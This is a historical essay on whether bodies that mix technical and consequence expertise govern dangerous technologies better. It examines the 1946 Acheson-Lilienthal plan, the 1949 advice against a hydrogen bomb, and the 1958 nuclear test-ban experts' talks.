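# Governing Dangerous Technologies Through Institutions That Combine Technical and Consequence Expertise

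## The claim, and how past institutions can test it

Governments rely on committees, commissions and regulators to control dangerous technologies such as nuclear reactors, engineered microbes and ozone-destroying chemicals. Some of these institutions draw their members from a single field. Others are mixed bodies, whose members are chosen so that people who know how the technology works take part in the same decision or assessment as people who know how it affects health, war, law, ecosystems or society. Governments have set up mixed bodies since the 1940s, and in the 2020s many people have called for wider expertise in AI policy too. The claim behind mixed bodies is that they govern dangerous technologies better than bodies with one kind of knowledge. Scientists and government advisers have argued about this claim for half a century, mostly from principle and from single cases.

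### Two kinds of knowledge

Technical expertise, such as a reactor engineer's, is knowledge of how a technology works, how it fails and what it will soon be able to do. *Science and Trans-Science* (Weinberg, 1972) gives an example that anyone trained in the field would agree with: if every safety rod in a boiling water reactor failed just as the turbine shut down, a catastrophe would follow unless the plant had further countermeasures.

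Consequence expertise is knowledge of what happens when people use a technology, misuse it or lose control of it. Doctors, ecologists, strategists, lawyers, ethicists and people who live with the results each have some of it. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, radioactive caesium fell on the sheep pastures of Cumbria, in northern England. The National Academies' *Understanding Risk* (1996), by a committee advising US agencies, describes how officials told farmers to keep their lambs out of the valleys and to apply for permission five days before selling any. The farmers knew that nobody can steer a flock across unfenced land, and that they had to sell when the animals, the pasture and the market allowed. Officials also promised that the problem would last only a few weeks, because they assumed that Cumbria's acid, organic soils would bind caesium as the clays of southern England do. It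 lasted much longer. A farmer would have spotted the problem with the advice about flocks at once, but spotting the mistake about soil probably required a soil chemist who knew Cumbria.

One person seldom has both kinds of knowledge, because each takes years to acquire, in different places. An engineer learns how components fail by testing them, while a farm worker learns from working beside other labourers how often they wear the protective gear that pesticide rules require. Even a brilliant expert in one field can misjudge what lies outside it. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to hold back their papers on nuclear fission, and some journals agreed. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay by Aidinoff and Kaiser in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues noticed the missing papers, took them as confirmation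 that the danger was real, and pressed Moscow harder. Szilard was right about the physics, but his plan also needed someone who knew how a rival would interpret the missing papers.

Experts on either side can narrow the gap. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans use the term interactional expertise for the ability to talk with specialists in their own terms, and to follow and question their reasoning, without being able to do their work. People pick it up through long conversation with the specialists. If Collins and Evans are right, members of a mixed body need to spend enough time on each other's subjects to ask useful questions, but the lawyers among them don't need to be able to run a reactor. Whether members learn enough depends on how long the body sits and how it works, as well as on who belongs to it.

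### Three versions of the claim

Supporters of mixed bodies can be making at least three claims. The weakest is that these bodies notice more risks. A stronger claim is that they make better decisions, meaning choices that take account of those risks and are sound given what people could have known at the time. The strongest is that they produce better outcomes, such as fewer accidents and deaths for the same benefit.

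Evidence for one version of the claim is not evidence for the next. In 1992 California began a project to rank environmental hazards and invited a wide range of citizens to take part. They pushed the project to consider how unevenly the risks fell across communities, which a ranking by size of risk would have missed. But according to the National Academies, the governor rejected the resulting approach almost immediately, so what the participants noticed did not improve the state's decision. Outcomes can also be good without much mixing of expertise. Airline and car safety improved fairly steadily for decades although, as the National Academies concede, few citizens understand the technologies.

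### Questions that science cannot answer

Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, made the best-known argument against leaving such matters to specialists. He used the term "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that can be stated in scientific language but that science cannot answer. His main example is the effect of low-level radiation. Experiments at high doses show that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, one two-hundredth as much, would raise the rate by half a per cent. That dose was close to the yearly limit that standard-setting bodies then accepted for the public. Testing for the increase directly would take about 8 billion mice at 95 per cent confidence, or 195 million at 60 per cent.

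Reactor accidents pose the same difficulty. Engineers estimate the probability of a catastrophe by tracing the chains of component failures that could lead to one and combining the known failure rates. In Weinberg's day, this gave a probability of around one in ten million per reactor per year. Nobody could run 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years to check the figure, or prove that the engineers had thought of every way a reactor could fail. Weinberg extended the term to predictions about individuals, such as President Kennedy's estimate of what Khrushchev would do in the Cuban missile crisis, and to value judgments, such as which branch of science deserves money.

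Weinberg wanted a different procedure for each sort of question. The supersonic airliner that the United States was then debating raised several. Experts agreed that more sunlight meant more skin cancer, so the ordinary methods of science could settle that. They disagreed about how far the exhaust would thin the ozone layer, and he thought a formal hearing with cross-examination might help there. Whether the aircraft was worth building was a political question. He thought scientists had a special duty to say where science stopped, and that they performed it badly. In a bitter dispute over low-level radiation, neither side would admit that science could not answer the question. Public involvement helps force scientists to admit such limits.

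A letter to the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, pointed out that Weinberg had mixed questions that science can never answer with questions it cannot answer yet. The difference matters when designing an institution, because if research later answers a question, the reason for giving outsiders a say in the answer no longer applies. Weinberg's argument also doesn't establish the claim about mixed bodies. It gives a reason to deny specialists the final say, but it doesn't show that anyone else would use it well.

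The National Academies go further and want outsiders involved from the start, when somebody decides what to study. Their committee distinguished analysis, which uses rigorous, repeatable methods that an expert community accepts, from deliberation, in which people exchange views, weigh evidence and try to persuade one another. It wanted the two joined at every step. When the public joins only after the analysis is complete, as is usual, specialists may answer a question that nobody else was asking. In 1994, for example, the US Environmental Protection Agency finished a $6 million reassessment of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, meant largely to settle how strongly it causes cancer. A town facing a new waste incinerator also has to consider many other chemicals, property values, and whether it already has more than its share of such plants.

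Even how we count deaths depends on point of view. Between 1950 and 1970, American coal mines became much safer in deaths per million tons of coal but slightly more dangerous in deaths per thousand miners. Both figures were correct, but a government planning its energy supply would look at deaths per ton, while a union leader would look at deaths per miner. Skill in statistics does not help an analyst decide which to publish.

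The argument about what specialists overlook is strong, but the evidence that joint deliberation corrects this is much weaker. The committee acknowledged that there was little systematic knowledge of what works. The National Academies add that many of the committee's own examples had never been carefully evaluated and that nobody had a clear definition of success. The recommendation rests on case studies and the experience of people who had worked on such decisions.

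### Keeping facts apart from choices

Thirteen years earlier, a committee of the same institution had given advice that seems to point the other way. Critics had attacked federal decisions on saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde, and Congress wanted to know whether regulators should go on doing the science behind their own rules. The reply was the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which everyone in the field calls the Red Book. (The Research Council is the operating arm of the National Academies.)

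The committee divided the work into risk assessment and risk management. Risk assessment uses the available facts to determine whether a substance causes an illness, how the probability of illness changes with the dose, how much exposure people receive, and how large the resulting risk is. Risk management weighs the possible responses, including their costs and politics. The committee recommended that agencies maintain a "clear conceptual distinction" between the two. Otherwise, an official's wish to ban or allow a chemical could influence the estimate of its danger, and a reader could not tell whether the estimate reflected evidence or preference.

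The Red Book's committee rejected moving risk assessment to a separate organisation, although people often cite the book as a case for isolating scientists. It also accepted that policy judgements enter every step where data run out. Its members included a law professor, a political scientist and a health official from the car workers' union. One member, D. Warner North, later observed in a 1993 report of the National Academies that practice had arguably gone too far in separating risk assessment from policy. The Red Book's main disagreement with *Understanding Risk* is about timing. The Red Book (1983) places the description of the risk at the end of the scientific work, as a summary. *Understanding Risk* (1996) calls that view "seriously deficient" because the choice of which harms to measure has already shaped the result by then.

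The science court would have separated facts from policy more strictly. A task force of a presidential advisory group proposed it in 1976, and its chief advocate was the engineer Arthur Kantrowitz. Under the procedure Physics Today described that year, advocates for the conflicting scientific views would agree on the wording of the question and choose the judges. Both sides would cross-examine witnesses and strike out whatever was not in dispute, and the judges would then report what they regarded as the facts. Kantrowitz (1977) explained in *Science Court Experiment* that the court would make no decision or recommendation about policy. Scientists who also argue for a policy risk losing the detachment that makes people listen to them. The judges were to be scientists from outside the disputed specialty, so even this scheme did not let specialists judge their own dispute. The court would do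 little for trans-scientific questions, though. On the question that would take 8 billion mice to answer, it could report only that nobody knows, and somebody would still have to set a limit.

Other objections concern what happens once a mixed body meets. A lay member, chosen for working outside the field, may have a seat but no influence. Weinberg cites the lawyer Harold Green, who argued that in reactor licensing hearings the public's representatives usually knew less than the applicant's. The National Academies acknowledge that poorly funded groups may not know which information matters, or how to present it so that regular participants will take it seriously. A mixed body can also deadlock, because people who profit from delay can always ask for more study and discussion sometimes hardens positions. Conversely, a chair in a hurry can lead members to settle on an answer before they have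 agreed what the problem is.

The hardest objection is that power matters more than knowledge. When US regulators negotiated a rule on the by-products of disinfecting drinking water, one significant party stayed away, then persuaded the Senate to override what the others had agreed. A regulator may also be captured, meaning that it serves the interests of those it regulates. Adding an ecologist to a committee doesn't fix that if the regulator can ignore the committee's advice.

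### What to ask of each case

These objections suggest four questions about any past institution. First, who sat on the body, and what did they know? Professional titles are a poor guide to this, since a doctor who has spent a career inside the nuclear industry may know little that the engineers don't. Second, what power did the body have? An advisory body makes recommendations that others may overrule, a licensing body can stop work by refusing permission, and an assessment panel reports on the state of knowledge without deciding anything. A body's mandate, meaning the task and powers that a law or founding document gives it, defines its formal power, but practice can differ. Third, how do its decisions differ from those in a comparison case, meaning a similar body, country or period that lacked the mix of expertise or had a different one? Fourth, what else could explain the result?

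Weinberg's comparison of American and Soviet reactors shows how much the last question can weaken a conclusion. Around 1970 American reactors had many layers of safety equipment. Until shortly before he wrote, Soviet pressurised water reactors did not even have containment shells, which are meant to hold in radioactivity after an accident. Soviet engineers thought the relevant accident was not credible, and that a shell would fail anyway if the accident were bad enough. Weinberg preferred the American approach and saw two possible causes. One was an influential expert committee on reactor safety, which would be a success for technical expertise. The other was the American public's access to the debate, which would support bringing in outsiders. He would not dismiss the second cause and could not separate it from the first. The Soviet Union then began to build containment shells too, although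 such debate was practically inaudible in public there, and Weinberg could not tell whether the American argument had influenced the change.

### Why history is weak evidence here

Nine cases spread over eighty years cannot support statistical analysis, and even a careful comparison of more similar cases was inconclusive. The National Research Council's Red Book committee studied four agencies of the American government that regulated long-term health risks, to learn which way of organising the science worked best. It found no clear advantage for any structure, because the agencies differed so much in their laws, staff, procedures and history, and changed so often. It called predictions about reorganisation "unavoidably judgmental".

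Mixed bodies also tend to appear when alarm is already high. Alarm brings money and press attention and makes companies nervous, any of which might improve safety regardless of who sits on the committee. The opposite bias is also possible. If the most contentious problems attract the broadest committees, those committees will seem to fail more often.

It is even harder to credit anyone with preventing a disaster. If 100 hypothetical reactors ran for 30 years, each with a one-in-ten-million chance of catastrophe per year, the fleet would almost certainly have a clean record. If the chance were a thousand times greater, one in ten thousand, the fleet would still have about a 74 per cent chance of a clean record. A regulator that had cut the danger a thousandfold would therefore probably have the same record after 30 years as one that had done nothing. But historians can often use surviving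 minutes, drafts and dissents to establish what a body noticed and what it chose. They can therefore test the first two versions of the claim better than the third, and experiments on groups can supply some of the controls that history lacks.

A lesson from one technology may also not apply to another. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found no perfect analogue. He noted that effective controls mostly work on physical things. A nuclear inspectorate may therefore have succeeded because inspectors can track uranium, regardless of who designed the inspections. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argued that differences between the technologies can make a comparison useful,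 if it shows why an arrangement that worked for one would fail for the other.

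## Atomic weapons: the 1946 control plan and the 1949 hydrogen bomb advice

At the end of 1945 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had promised to help bring them under international control. On 24 January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission to draft proposals, so the American government needed a plan to present. A small mixed board wrote one in seven weeks. Three years later, after the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb, a committee of scientists and engineers advised against a crash programme to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, was the leading figure in both groups, but neither group's recommendations were carried out.

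### Five men and seven weeks

Secretary of State James Byrnes had given the problem to a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy. Its other members were Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had run wartime research; General Leslie Groves, who had headed the Manhattan Project to build the bomb; and John McCloy, a former Assistant Secretary of War. Acheson thought the committee lacked the time and technical knowledge for the job and asked for a board of consultants. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, led the board. The other consultants were Oppenheimer; Charles Thomas, a chemist and vice president of Monsanto; Harry Winne, an engineer and vice president of General Electric; and Chester Barnard, president of New Jersey Bell Telephone.

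Three of the board's five members had technical expertise, and the other two knew how large organisations behave. None was a diplomat, a soldier or a specialist on the Soviet Union. Acheson's committee, which reviewed the board's drafts, had more experience of war and diplomacy.

The board first met on 23 January and dated its report 16 March. Its members toured the uranium plant at Oak Ridge and the laboratory at Los Alamos, spent days questioning scientists, industrialists and geologists, and met almost continuously from 25 February. As they recounted in the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), the problem at first looked so hard that they meant only to list options, with the strengths and limits of each, and to recommend nothing. The five were "far apart at the outset", but after a month they agreed that a plan was possible and agreed on its essentials. They thought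 others who studied the facts as closely might well agree too.

This is encouraging evidence that members of a mixed body can learn from one another, but it comes from the members themselves. They may have reasoned their way to a shared view, or the others may have just accepted Oppenheimer's. He knew far more nuclear physics than Lilienthal or Barnard, and *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a history published by Los Alamos, names him as the main author of the final text.

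### Owning the dangerous half

The board rejected the obvious way to control atomic energy, which was to let each country run its own plants, have every government promise not to make bombs, and send inspectors to check. Most of the steps that lead to reactor fuel also lead to a bomb, so an inspector at a lawful plant would have to judge what its owners intended. Inspectors would need to know as much as the people they inspected, and good scientists were unlikely to want a job policing others. A large force of foreign inspectors would also cause friction everywhere, including in America. An engineer would see the problem of intent, while a telephone executive or the head of a public utility would know the problems of recruitment, morale and resentment well, although the report doesn't show which member raised them.

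The board proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority should control all dangerous activities. It would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, mine and refine them, and run every plant that enriched uranium or made plutonium. It would also do the research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do safer work under licence, such as making radioactive tracers for medicine or running small research reactors. A country that opened its own uranium mine would then be committing a violation, whatever its motive. The board wrote in the State Department report that it is easier to discover "an operation that should not be going on at all" than to find out whether a lawful one is being used to hide illegal work.

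Under the plan, the Authority would spread its plants around the world so that no country would gain a large advantage by seizing those on its soil. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, reports that the board expected a country that seized plants to need about a year to make enough bombs to pose a serious threat. Other countries could use that year to respond, by conventional war if necessary.

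### The denaturing mistake

The plan's division between safe and dangerous work depended partly on the board's claim that engineers could "denature" fissile material, the uranium-235 or plutonium that sustains a chain reaction in both bombs and reactors. The board wrote that adding another isotope of the same element would leave the material usable in a reactor but not readily usable in a bomb. Isotopes of an element behave alike chemically, so removing the added isotope would take a separation plant like those at Oak Ridge, though smaller.

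If denaturing worked, the Authority could lease denatured fuel to national power stations. The board estimated that a country that diverted fuel from one of these stations might need two or three years to turn it into a few bombs. About half of all atomic power could then be in national or private hands. The board warned in the State Department report that new discoveries might make denatured material usable in weapons, and that somebody would have to keep reconsidering what counted as safe. Public discussion gave more weight to denaturing, which Time called the "heart & soul" of the report.

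The State Department published the report on 28 March 1946. Groves then brought together twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer and Thomas, to explain how much protection denaturing offered. In a statement that the State Department released on 9 April, they wrote that in some cases denaturing would still allow a bomb, but a much weaker one. A country could probably build separation plants and process enough material for a significant number of bombs in one to three years. They considered it unwise to count on even a year's delay unless there was good reason to believe that no such plants already existed, but they still expected denaturing to help as part of a larger system. In 1972, however, Wu noted that nobody had yet demonstrated denaturing in practice.

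This episode weakens the case that mixing expertise catches errors. The board overrated denaturing in the subject it knew best, and its two administrators could not have noticed. Outside physicists couldn't check the claim either, because the details were secret. Correcting the impression took more technical experts, two of whom had signed the original report.

The board also assumed that useful uranium deposits were few enough to control. Fred Searls, a mining engineer who worked on the next stage of the plan, doubted that anyone could manage them all. He turned out to be right, since prospectors soon found uranium where nobody had expected it. But mining executives who disliked international ownership also argued that it was impractical, which made his sound technical warning hard to tell from lobbying.

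### Baruch's version and the Soviet refusal

The board deliberately left the negotiations to others. Its members wrote in the State Department report that the order in which America gave up its advantages would depend on the motives of other countries, and that this was a matter for high policy. Wu regards this as a serious weakness of the whole American effort. Officials concentrated on a system that would work technically and said very little about what might lead the Soviet Union to accept it.

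On 18 March President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal. Members of Congress were afraid of giving away atomic secrets, and trusted Baruch. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm him without a hearing. Baruch filled most of his delegation with bankers. The members of the board and of Acheson's committee declined to keep serving under him, partly because they wanted to remain free to criticise his policy. John Hancock, one of Baruch's deputies, did not much regret this, because he thought scientists carried the "inelasticity" of their own work into politics.

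Baruch opened his speech to the UN commission on 14 June 1946 by saying, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). He kept the idea of an international authority but changed its terms. He replaced its ownership of mines with a vaguer "dominion", added punishments for countries that broke the rules, and insisted that no permanent member of the UN Security Council should be able to veto those punishments. The United States would destroy its bombs only after the control system was in place.

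Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, then work out the controls. He rejected any change to the veto. The UN commission then asked its scientific committee whether control was possible. In October the scientists reported that they knew of no technical reason why control would be impossible. But they had reached agreement by leaving politics out, and the Soviet member called the conclusions "hypothetical and conditional". On 31 December the commission sent the Security Council a report based largely on the American plan. Ten members approved it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The commission declared a deadlock in May 1948, and the talks stopped in November 1949.

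The plan might have failed even without Baruch's changes. Summerscales reports that Soviet officials were cautiously interested in the board's version and rejected Baruch's at once, and the veto clause was certainly easy for Gromyko to attack. But Gromyko also called international ownership, the board's central idea, "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" because it would let outsiders interfere in a country's internal affairs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Someone who knew the Soviet government well could have warned the board how Moscow would react to foreign managers and inspectors. That might have led to a more modest plan, but not necessarily one that Stalin would accept while his own scientists were making progress on a bomb.

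Baruch's team also believed it had more time than it did. In 1945 Bush and Conant, two of the government's scientific advisers, had estimated that the Soviet Union would need three or four years to build a bomb, while Groves thought 20 years more likely. Byrnes gave Baruch's delegation the impression that the Russians knew little about the subject. The Soviet test came in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, as Bush and Conant had forecast, but the government had not acted on their estimate.

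Some of the board's design survived in a weaker form. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear plants but never received the ownership the board thought essential.

### A technical committee considers the hydrogen bomb

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put American atomic weapons under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which later regulated reactors as well. The Act also created a nine-member General Advisory Committee, appointed by the president. *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee* (Buckley, Conant and colleagues, 1952) explained that the committee's job was to advise the Commission on "scientific and technical matters". In 1949 Oppenheimer was chairman, and the other members included Conant, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, and the chemist Glenn Seaborg. All nine were scientists or engineers.

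After the Soviet test, several scientists and politicians wanted an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, which insiders called the Super. An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms. The Super would use an atomic bomb to heat deuterium, a form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused and released much more energy. Adding more deuterium, which was cheap, would make a bigger explosion, so the weapon's size had no theoretical limit. The committee expected the Super to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing bombs and to devastate 20 to 100 times the area. The radius of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of the energy, so the area grows with the energy to the power of two-thirds, or about 22 times for a hundredfold increase in energy and 100 times for a thousandfold one.

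The committee met on 29 and 30 October 1949, without Seaborg, who was in Europe. It heard from a senior State Department official, the Commission's intelligence staff, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and several other officers. People with consequence expertise therefore took part only as witnesses.

None of the eight members present would endorse a high-priority programme. The same report of the General Advisory Committee (1949) recommended more tactical atomic bombs and urgent studies of how to produce more fissile material, so the members were not opposed to nuclear weapons in general. Oppenheimer, Conant and four others argued in a majority annex that the United States should never build the Super, because it might become "a weapon of genocide" and its dangers outweighed any military advantage. In a separate annex, Fermi and Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing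 considered in any light", but wanted Truman to invite other countries to join in a pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge, and could retaliate with the atomic bombs it already had.

### Which judgements held up

The committee's main technical forecast was sound. It gave an "imaginative and concerted attack" a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, and the United States exploded its first full-scale thermonuclear device in November 1952, three years after the forecast. The forecast was partly lucky, because further calculations at Los Alamos made the design the committee had in mind look worse, and success depended on a new idea in 1951. But the committee had said that the existing theory was uncertain and that only a full test could show whether a design would work.

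In a less noticed forecast, the committee wrongly saw no prospect that smaller hydrogen bombs would be an economical alternative to atomic ones, and Fermi and Rabi wrote that the Super would be an advantage only if it were at least 100 times as powerful. Designers later produced thermonuclear warheads that were much less powerful than this and light enough for missiles, and both superpowers built them in large numbers. The error also affected the committee's moral argument, which condemned a bomb that could only destroy whole regions.

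Their judgements about the Soviet Union varied in accuracy. The majority thought it far from certain that Soviet scientists could build a hydrogen bomb within ten years. The Soviet Union tested one that drew part of its energy from fusion in August 1953, and a true multi-stage weapon in November 1955. The Atomic Energy Commission was more accurate when it told Truman that the Russians could probably build the bomb about as fast as the Americans.

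The majority also argued that an American programme would not deter the Soviet Union from starting its own, and nothing that happened later contradicts this. But the argument weakens the hope, in the same annex, that America could limit war by setting an example. If an American hydrogen bomb would not deter Soviet leaders from building one, American restraint might not have stopped them either. This objection applies less to Fermi and Rabi's proposal, because it asked for a Soviet pledge and included a way to detect violations.

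Whether it was wrong to build the hydrogen bomb is a trans-scientific question in Weinberg's sense, and events cannot settle it. The scientists' own history suggests that physics did not settle it for them either. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) traces how often they changed their minds. Oppenheimer and Fermi supported work on the bomb during the war. In September 1945 both belonged to a panel that opposed it on moral grounds; another member, Arthur Compton, wrote that the panel would rather lose a war than win it with such a weapon. By 1948 Compton wanted America to have it first. Fermi pressed for research on it from 1947, and Oppenheimer's committee approved slow work until the Soviet test. These changes followed relations with Moscow much more closely than any technical discovery. Edward Teller, who knew as much about the subject as anyone, supported the weapon throughout,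 arguing that if it was possible, American restraint could only delay it.

### Truman's decision

On 9 November the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, now chaired by Lilienthal, sent Truman their own views, collected in *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949). Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and the physicist Henry Smyth advised against the programme. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control and, if that failed, to build the bomb with the military's agreement. Dean argued that renouncing the bomb would hand the Soviet Union a possible monopoly, alarm western Europe and have no good effect on the Kremlin. He also objected to giving up a weapon before anyone had properly studied its military value. Smyth reached the opposite conclusion but admitted that, after eight years of thinking about such questions, he had a "lack of special competence"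 in them.

Truman sent the memorandum to Acheson, who had become Secretary of State. Members of Congress's joint committee on atomic energy had visited the weapons laboratories and were already pressing to start at once. In January the Joint Chiefs of Staff submitted a paper commenting on the advisory committee's military views. The scientists had gone well beyond their mandate in discussing deterrence and world opinion, and the military had a much stronger claim to be heard on deterrence. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb.

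Secrecy made it harder for the advisers to find allies. They had asked the government to declassify enough about the Super for the president to explain the choice to the public. Instead, nearly all the argument took place in private, and many scientists learned of the issue too late to influence it.

The committee's best-known defender is Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory. He reviewed the decision in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, published in Scientific American in October 1975, after the government had declassified the report. According to the magazine's summary of his finding, the committee's opposition "appears now to have been basically correct". York also tried to work out how the arms race would have gone if the United States had held back. The Commission's 1949 technical assessment gives his side some support. The Commission found that,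 by 1956, building Supers might not let America destroy a much larger area in retaliation than it could by putting the same effort into more atomic bombs, so waiting a few years might have done little harm.

Dean's objections still apply to York's defence. The area destroyed is only one measure of military strength, and a Soviet lead might have frightened America's allies even if it made no difference in a war. The Soviet test in 1953 also came just nine months after the American one, which suggests that Soviet work was well under way before the Soviets could have learned much from the American test. This evidence supports waiting more strongly than it supports the claim that waiting would have stopped the race.

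### What happened to the advisers

In December 1953 the Commission, which Strauss now chaired, suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance over 24 allegations against him. Physics Today's *Planning reactions to the Oppenheimer security-clearance review* (2026) recounts what followed. His opponents pointed to his links with Communists in the late 1930s and early 1940s, but they opposed him partly because he had argued against the hydrogen bomb. A three-member board heard the case and recommended, by two votes to one, on 27 May 1954 that he lose his clearance. The Commission agreed by four votes to one on 29 June, with Smyth voting for Oppenheimer. Many scientists protested because they thought the decision would reduce the influence of scientific advice on policy. The decision also gave future advisers a reason to hesitate before opposing a weapon that the government wanted.

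The 1946 board had also lacked power, but it had more influence. Its idea of an international authority became American policy, and in 1948 the UN General Assembly approved a plan based on it by 40 votes to 6. The board's mix of members may have helped by producing a scheme that administrators could imagine running, but timing is at least as good an explanation. The board offered a detailed plan when the government had none, and the United States would have to give up its bombs only if the Soviet Union agreed to the rest of the plan. The General Advisory Committee, by contrast, asked Truman to forgo a new weapon just after the American monopoly had ended.

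The committee lacked mixed membership, but its members still raised the moral and strategic problems without being asked. They had no authority to decide them. The Commission normally decided for itself, after consulting the Defense Department, whether to develop a new type of weapon. In 1949 a majority of its five members agreed with the scientists, but all five thought the Super was too important for them to decide, so they passed the question to Truman.

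## The nuclear test ban: scientists negotiating on their own

The scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 had gone well beyond their technical brief. In 1958 the American government tried to keep facts and policy apart in its talks with the Soviet Union about banning nuclear tests. Scientists from both sides would first work out whether anyone could detect a secret test, and diplomats would then negotiate the treaty. The scientists reached agreement in seven weeks. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth, 1998) shows that at their next major meeting, in 1959, they disagreed along national lines about instruments, theories and how to handle data.

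### Why the scientists went first

Public alarm about radioactive fallout had grown since March 1954, when the United States exploded a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. As in 1946, American officials wanted controls in place before a ban, while Soviet officials wanted the ban first. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a large series of tests, announced that it would stop testing and asked the other nuclear powers to do the same. The United States was about to start a large series of its own.

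On 28 April President Eisenhower wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to propose technical talks. He called such studies "necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". If experts settled the practical details beforehand, a treaty could start to work soon after governments ratified it. Khrushchev had dismissed the idea six days earlier because he thought that experts could contribute nothing until governments had agreed to stop testing, and that studying the problem would only cause delay. He nevertheless accepted Eisenhower's proposal on 9 May.

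Eisenhower's reasoning was sensible, but his government also had other motives. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) draws on interviews with Eisenhower and most of the American scientists who took part. It found that the State Department had drafted the letter without consulting the Defense Department or the Atomic Energy Commission. Officials hoped to weaken Soviet propaganda while the American tests went ahead, and to find out whether the Soviet Union would accept inspection. They had not decided what to do if the experts agreed.

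John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, told reporters on 10 June that the experts had "complete authority" to treat detection as "a purely scientific technical matter". He did not anticipate "any need for political guidance". But the experts could not design a detection network without knowing how small an explosion it had to detect, and no affordable network would detect every explosion. The right threshold depended on what a country could gain from small secret tests and how much risk its rivals would tolerate. Several scientists urged the administration to choose a threshold, but it did not. When the physicist Hans Bethe presented a study of the test ban to the National Security Council that April, the council spent about 40 minutes on the military balance and five on detection.

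### Geneva, summer 1958

The Conference of Experts opened on 1 July 1958 and held 30 sessions. The American government had tried to balance its team's views on a test ban. James Fisk of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who chaired the team, was neutral, Robert Bacher mildly favoured a ban, and Ernest Lawrence opposed it. All three were physicists, and the American diplomats attended only as junior advisers. The Soviet team included a senior diplomat, Semen Tsarapkin, as a full member. He never spoke in the formal sessions, but the other participants could see that he played a crucial part in deciding what his side would accept.

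The experts agreed fairly easily where they had plenty of data. Scoville, who advised the Western team, described the talks in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*. When Soviet scientists overestimated how far away instruments could pick up the pressure wave from an explosion in the air, three Western scientists worked overnight on more than 200 measurements from real tests. The Soviet side then accepted the shorter Western ranges almost unchanged.

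For underground explosions, the experts had data from only one test, an American one called Rainier, in September 1957. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons, equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT. Seismographs can detect such explosions, but they also record earthquakes. The best way to tell the two apart was by the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so every station should first record a push away from the source, whereas in an earthquake some stations usually first record a pull towards it. This method works only if the first movement stands out from the background shaking.

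The Soviet team proposed 100 to 110 control posts around the world. Western scientists estimated that these would identify 90 per cent of underground explosions of 20 kilotons but only 5 per cent of those of 1 kiloton. Two Americans calculated that identifying 90 per cent at 1 kiloton would take about 650 posts. The two sides settled on 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships, which would work well down to about 5 kilotons. Still, each year 20 to 100 earthquakes equivalent to 5 kilotons or more would look like possible explosions, and inspectors might have to visit the sites.

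This compromise set the threshold, which the politicians had not done. When the Western team presented its outline on 5 August, Fisk suggested a report describing all three networks, with the strengths and limits of each, but Yevgeny Fedorov, the Soviet chairman, would accept only one. Over the next six days, Fisk tried desperately but failed to get the American government to say whether it could accept the risk. On 21 August, the experts announced that a "workable and effective" control system was technically feasible, within stated limits.

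Jacobson and Stein doubted that the work had been purely technical, and Scoville's account supports them. He counted three major political concessions by the Soviet side, on air-sampling aircraft, the number of posts and inspection. He also thought the Soviet Union had no plans to test in secret and would openly abandon a ban rather than risk being caught. The Soviet Union announced its decision to resume testing in 1961 before it did so.

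### New tests and a big hole

Diplomats began negotiating a treaty on 31 October 1958. That autumn the United States had carried out several more underground tests, including one of 5 kilotons and one of around 20. American seismologists used them to recalculate the size of the Rainier signal and reduced its magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06. Magnitude is a logarithmic measure of signal strength, and small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, so even this small correction greatly increased the number of earthquakes that could be mistaken for a test. The first movement also had to be three times as strong as the background noise, rather than twice. The Americans now estimated that there would be at least 200 to 1,000 suspicious events of 5 kilotons or more a year, at least ten times the earlier estimate.

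The correction was within the margin of error of 0.4 either way, and the seismologists who first briefed the diplomats did not think it very significant. But the diplomats had started from a single agreed network, so an ordinary scientific revision looked like an attempt to go back on a deal. The American government presented the new figures in January 1959, and Soviet diplomats refused for months to discuss them.

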